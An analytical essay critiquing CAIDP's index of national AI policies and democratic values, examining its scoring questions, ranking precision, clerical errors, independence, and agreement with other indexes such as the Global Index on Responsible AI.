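### Do the scores measure democratic values?

In 2020 Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, scored 6.0 and Taiwan 5.5, while China and Mexico tied at 5.0. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that rates democracy in 167 countries and regions, ranked Taiwan 11th in 2020 and eighth in 2021, ahead of Japan and South Korea, according to the Taipei Times article *Taiwan Asia's top democracy*.

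| 2020 edition | Saudi Arabia | Taiwan | China | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 OECD/G20 principles endorsed | Y | N | Y | Y |
| Q2 OECD principles implemented | P | P | P | P |
| Q3 Universal Declaration endorsed | P | Y | Y | Y |
| Q4 Universal Declaration implemented | P | Y | P | P |
| Q5 Public participation | Y | P | P | N |
| Q6 Access to documents | Y | P | P | N |
| Q7 Independent oversight | P | P | N | P |
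| Q8 Principles in national policy | P | Y | Y | P |
| Q9 Algorithmic transparency | N | N | N | N |
| Q10 Universal Guidelines | N | N | N | N |
| Q11 Social Contract | P | P | N | N |
| Q12 Privacy resolutions | N | N | N | Y |
| Score | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Saudi Arabia scored a full point higher than Taiwan for endorsing the OECD/G20 AI Principles (Q1), and half a point higher on both public participation (Q5) and access to policy documents (Q6). Taiwan scored half a point higher than Saudi Arabia on each of three questions: endorsing the Universal Declaration (Q3), implementing it (Q4) and including principles such as fairness in national AI policy (Q8). Without Q1, Taiwan would have led 5.5 to 5.0.

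Q1 in practice tested membership of the OECD or the G20. All 25 countries with a Y belonged to at least one of them, and the five with an N (Kazakhstan, Rwanda, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand) belonged to neither. CAIDP would have given a non-member the point for signing up separately, but none of the five had. CAIDP asked the question because endorsement gives a baseline for judging whether a country follows international norms. It agreed that endorsement alone was not enough, but nearly every country got the same mark for implementation (Q2), so Q2 did little to correct the effect of Q1.

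Membership is only part of the explanation. Saudi Arabia got full marks for public participation in AI policy, while Taiwan, France and the United States got a P, and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom got an N. The question covers only AI policy, and a government with no elected national legislature can still consult the public on its AI strategy. Saudi Arabia also got a P for policies in the spirit of the Social Contract for the Age of AI, which Dukakis described in his foreword as building "on the foundation of democratic governments". Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States got an N.

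Even without the five questions about support for a text (Q1, Q3, Q10, Q11 and Q12), Saudi Arabia ties with Taiwan at 4.0, and China beats Mexico by 3.0 to 2.0. Mexico tied with China on the full twelve questions only because Mexico's privacy authority sponsored both Global Privacy Assembly resolutions. China did better than Mexico on participation, documents and the content of its AI policy, all of which a government can provide without being democratic.

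CAIDP could fairly reply that it rates AI policies and that a democracy can have a weak one. Its questions on public participation and documents may show that Mexico had done little about AI by 2020. But a reader who sees "democratic values" in the title could easily take Mexico's tie with China as a judgement on the two political systems.

Only Q4 covers a government's general human rights record, and some of the 2020 answers to it are hard to reconcile with the Freedom House ratings that CAIDP relied on. Rwanda got a Y although Freedom House rated it Not Free. China, also rated Not Free, got the same P as Mexico, which was rated Partly Free.

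In the 2022 edition, CAIDP introduced a stricter link to Freedom House's categories, which would have changed the order of countries if applied earlier. If "Not Free" means an N, China's 2020 score would have been 4.5, below Mexico's. Saudi Arabia would have fallen to 5.5, level with Taiwan, and Rwanda would have lost a full point. Several reviewers still wanted a more detailed treatment of human rights, and CAIDP said it would take this up in the next edition.

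Simple addition also lets a country make up for a poor human rights record with points from elsewhere. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which rates 135 countries and jurisdictions, researchers look for cases in which a government uses AI for purposes such as social scoring or biometric surveillance, and apply a penalty to the country's final score. Even this penalty is fairly mild, since a country with four or more such cases keeps 90% of its score.

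CAIDP's formula has no extra penalty for excluding civil society. The 12 questions count equally, so a country that gets an N on public participation loses one point. Rotenberg said in 2026 that countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I. That is true only if the Tier I cutoff is high enough that losing one point rules a country out, or if CAIDP has added a separate rule.

#### The effect of the UNESCO question

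CAIDP's announcement of the 2021 edition gives no scores for Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, China or Mexico. It says the new edition takes account of the UNESCO Recommendation, which probably made Taiwan's position worse, because Taiwan is the only one of the four that is not a UNESCO member. If CAIDP replaced the Social Contract question with one on endorsing the Recommendation and changed nothing else, Saudi Arabia rose to 6.5, China and Mexico rose to 6.0 and remained tied, and Taiwan fell to 5.0.

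A question also does little to rank countries if nearly all of them get the same mark. Of the 30 countries in the 2020 edition, all but Israel, Taiwan and the United States belonged to UNESCO when it adopted the Recommendation. An endorsement question would therefore have given different marks to 27 × 3 = 81 of the 435 possible pairs of countries, or 19%. The question on algorithmic transparency did so for 297 pairs, or 68%.

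Countries outside UNESCO could not earn the point for adopting its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and Freedom House rated all three of them Free. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, all rated Not Free, could earn it. CAIDP partly addressed this a year later when it began to score implementation of the Recommendation, but a country that never adopted the text has less reason to implement it.

### How precise are they?

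The 2020 ranking has only 11 different scores for 30 countries, so a small change can move a country several places. South Korea was one of five countries in joint sixth place with 8.5 points. Another half point would have put it in joint third with France, Italy and Spain. Mexico, in joint 25th place, would have risen to joint 22nd with another half point, or to joint 19th with another full point.

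How much this matters depends on how often researchers would disagree about an answer. CAIDP has published no figure for this, but suppose, as an illustration, that a second researcher working alone would change one in five of the answers on Q4 to Q8 by half a point. Each question would then have a variance of 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05, and the five together would have 0.25. The standard deviation would be half a point for a country's score and about 0.7 points for the gap between two countries. Saudi Arabia's lead over Taiwan would then mean very little, but chance would be unlikely to explain Germany's three-point lead over the United States.

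Index makers can measure disagreement by having two people code the same country separately and comparing their answers. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. CAIDP's account of its 2020 method includes no test of agreement between raters, unlike *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an index of AI companies and other providers. The weekly group reviews of drafts probably caught mistakes, but they left no record of how much people would have differed if they had worked separately.

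The clerical errors in the 2020 edition also changed countries' ranks. Poland has 6.5 points in the ranking, level with Brazil and India, but 7.0 in the grid, which would have put it 16th on its own. China and Turkey have identical answers on all 12 questions, but the ranking puts Turkey half a point higher. Russia's correct total is the same as Saudi Arabia's and higher than Taiwan's.

Rotenberg wrote in the preface that the CAIDP team had probably missed key developments. He promised to post additions before the next edition and invited readers to send corrections. The volunteers' short schedule makes the arithmetic errors easier to understand, but a spreadsheet formula would have prevented them.

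Adeleke and colleagues describe more thorough checks for the Global Index on Responsible AI. A coordinator or regional supervisor reviews each country researcher's work, a separate reviewer assesses the coding and the evidence, and a central team looks for inconsistencies between countries. A statistical audit also recalculated the ranking under 47 combinations of modelling choices, such as different weights and ways of averaging. Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for each country, based on the models closest to their own method. Canada is 25th, with a range of 18 to 26, and China is 42nd, with a range of 40 to 72.

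Even among those closer models, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places. The ranges show how much a rank depends on the formula but don't include mistakes in reading the evidence, so the full uncertainty must be larger. CAIDP's formula is much simpler, but it also involves choices, such as giving all 12 questions equal weight.

Comparisons between years need even more caution. Adeleke and colleagues changed their method between editions, so they compared only the evidence they had collected in the same way both times, not the overall scores. CAIDP also changed its metrics, but it still compared countries' 2020 and 2021 ratings on its launch page for the 2021 edition. Its review of the earlier ratings helps keep the 2021 scores consistent with one another, but a fair comparison between years would also require scoring the countries' 2020 policies on the 2021 questions.

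### Is CAIDP independent of what it scores?

CAIDP campaigns for some of the policies that earn points. In 2020, two of the 12 questions were about texts by people close to the project: the Universal Guidelines for AI, which Rotenberg had helped to write, and the Boston Global Forum's Social Contract.

These two questions had a modest effect on the ranking, partly because no country could score more than half a point on either. Without them, and with Italy's total corrected, Germany still comes first and Italy second. Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which scored zero on both questions, rise from joint sixth to joint third with Canada, overtaking France and Spain. The leading group stays the same except that Sweden catches up with Australia, Japan and South Korea.

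The overlap has continued in later editions. CAIDP now gives countries credit for endorsing the Council of Europe's AI treaty. According to Rotenberg's slides of May 2026, CAIDP helped draft the treaty and ran a campaign, AI-Treaty-Now, to win support for it. The same slides list national governments, the Council of Europe, the EU, the OECD and UNESCO among the bodies that CAIDP advises. So CAIDP advises both the bodies that wrote the texts it uses as standards and some institutions of the kind it rates.

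Some of these bodies also praise the index. Rotenberg quotes Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, who called it "a trusted global reference". Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, wrote in an endorsement on CAIDP's website that UNESCO was "proud to partner with CAIDP". Such praise carries less weight than praise from someone with no stake in the texts being promoted, though neither statement is evidence that anyone changed a country's mark.

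The first index had a similar connection. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, CAIDP released it in conjunction with an award that the institute and the Boston Global Forum presented to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All nine EU countries in that edition got full marks on algorithmic transparency, but those marks followed from a published rule about the GDPR, which any reader can check.

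CAIDP responds to doubts about its independence mainly by pointing to its openness and its use of evidence. It publishes its answers to the survey questions and supports the country reports with footnotes, more than 1,000 in the 2020 edition and 8,546 in the 2026 edition. It also says that scores rest on what Rotenberg's slides call "objective, verifiable actions" by governments. CAIDP was more cautious in 2020, when it acknowledged an "inherent bias in the construction of all surveys", including their focus and the wording of their questions, and cited Max Weber's 1904 essay on objectivity in social science.

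Whether a country has signed a treaty is a fact, but CAIDP chose to make that signature count as much as independent oversight. A reader who disagrees can leave the question out and add up the rest. This works less well for public participation or oversight, where the mark itself depends on the researchers' judgement and the footnotes list the evidence but not the reason it earned a P instead of a Y. CAIDP's ties to governments matter more for those questions.

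Other indexes have similar difficulties. Adeleke and colleagues call their statistical audit independent, but Daniela Benavente, a co-author of their index, also co-wrote the user guide to the auditing tool.

### Do other indexes agree?

Indexes that count technical capacity rank countries very differently. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, put the United States first and Singapore second in its Government AI Readiness Index for 2021. CAIDP put both in Tier III for the same year. The AGILE Index of February 2025, which rated 14 countries, ranked the United States first and China second.

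The indexes rank countries differently mostly because they measure different things. Oxford Insights measures how ready a government is to use AI in public services, and a strong technology industry and good digital infrastructure raise a country's score. A government can be well prepared to use AI and still give people little say over how it uses it. The AGILE Index counts a country's level of AI development along with its governance. CAIDP leaves out research and investment, which are among the main strengths of the United States and China.

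The Global Index on Responsible AI is a better comparison because it also starts from human rights and draws on the UNESCO Recommendation. The table lists the Global Index's ranks beside CAIDP's tiers published in the same year.

| | CAIDP 2026 tier | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | I | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | I | 5 | 5–13 |
| United Kingdom | I | 7 | 6–11 |
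| Switzerland | I | 19 | 7–19 |
| Japan | I | 24 | 15–24 |
| Canada | I | 25 | 18–26 |
| Germany | II | 6 | 6–8 |
| South Korea | II | 37 | 37–44 |
| United States | III | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | IV | 42 | 40–72 |
| India | IV | 46 | 37–55 |

The two measures broadly agree. Adeleke and colleagues rank all six countries in CAIDP's top tier among the first 25 of 135, and China and India are the lowest of these 11 on both measures. But CAIDP put the United States a tier below South Korea, while Adeleke and colleagues ranked the United States ten places above South Korea. Timing may explain some of this difference. Adeleke and colleagues collected their evidence between November 2023 and September 2025, starting under President Biden, while CAIDP marked the United States down for the Trump administration's later actions.

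None of this can confirm the 2021 scores, because policies changed a great deal in between, but it does help with the question of China and Mexico. Adeleke and colleagues ranked Mexico 81st, 39 places below China, even though they gave 30% of the weight to background conditions such as the rule of law and data protection. Another 60% went to AI policies and government programmes, of which China has many. Mexico's possible ranks run from 63 to 85 and overlap with China's, so the order is not certain. Still, their index, which has more indicators than CAIDP's and penalises harmful government uses of AI, was even less favourable to Mexico than CAIDP's 2020 index, in which the two countries tied.
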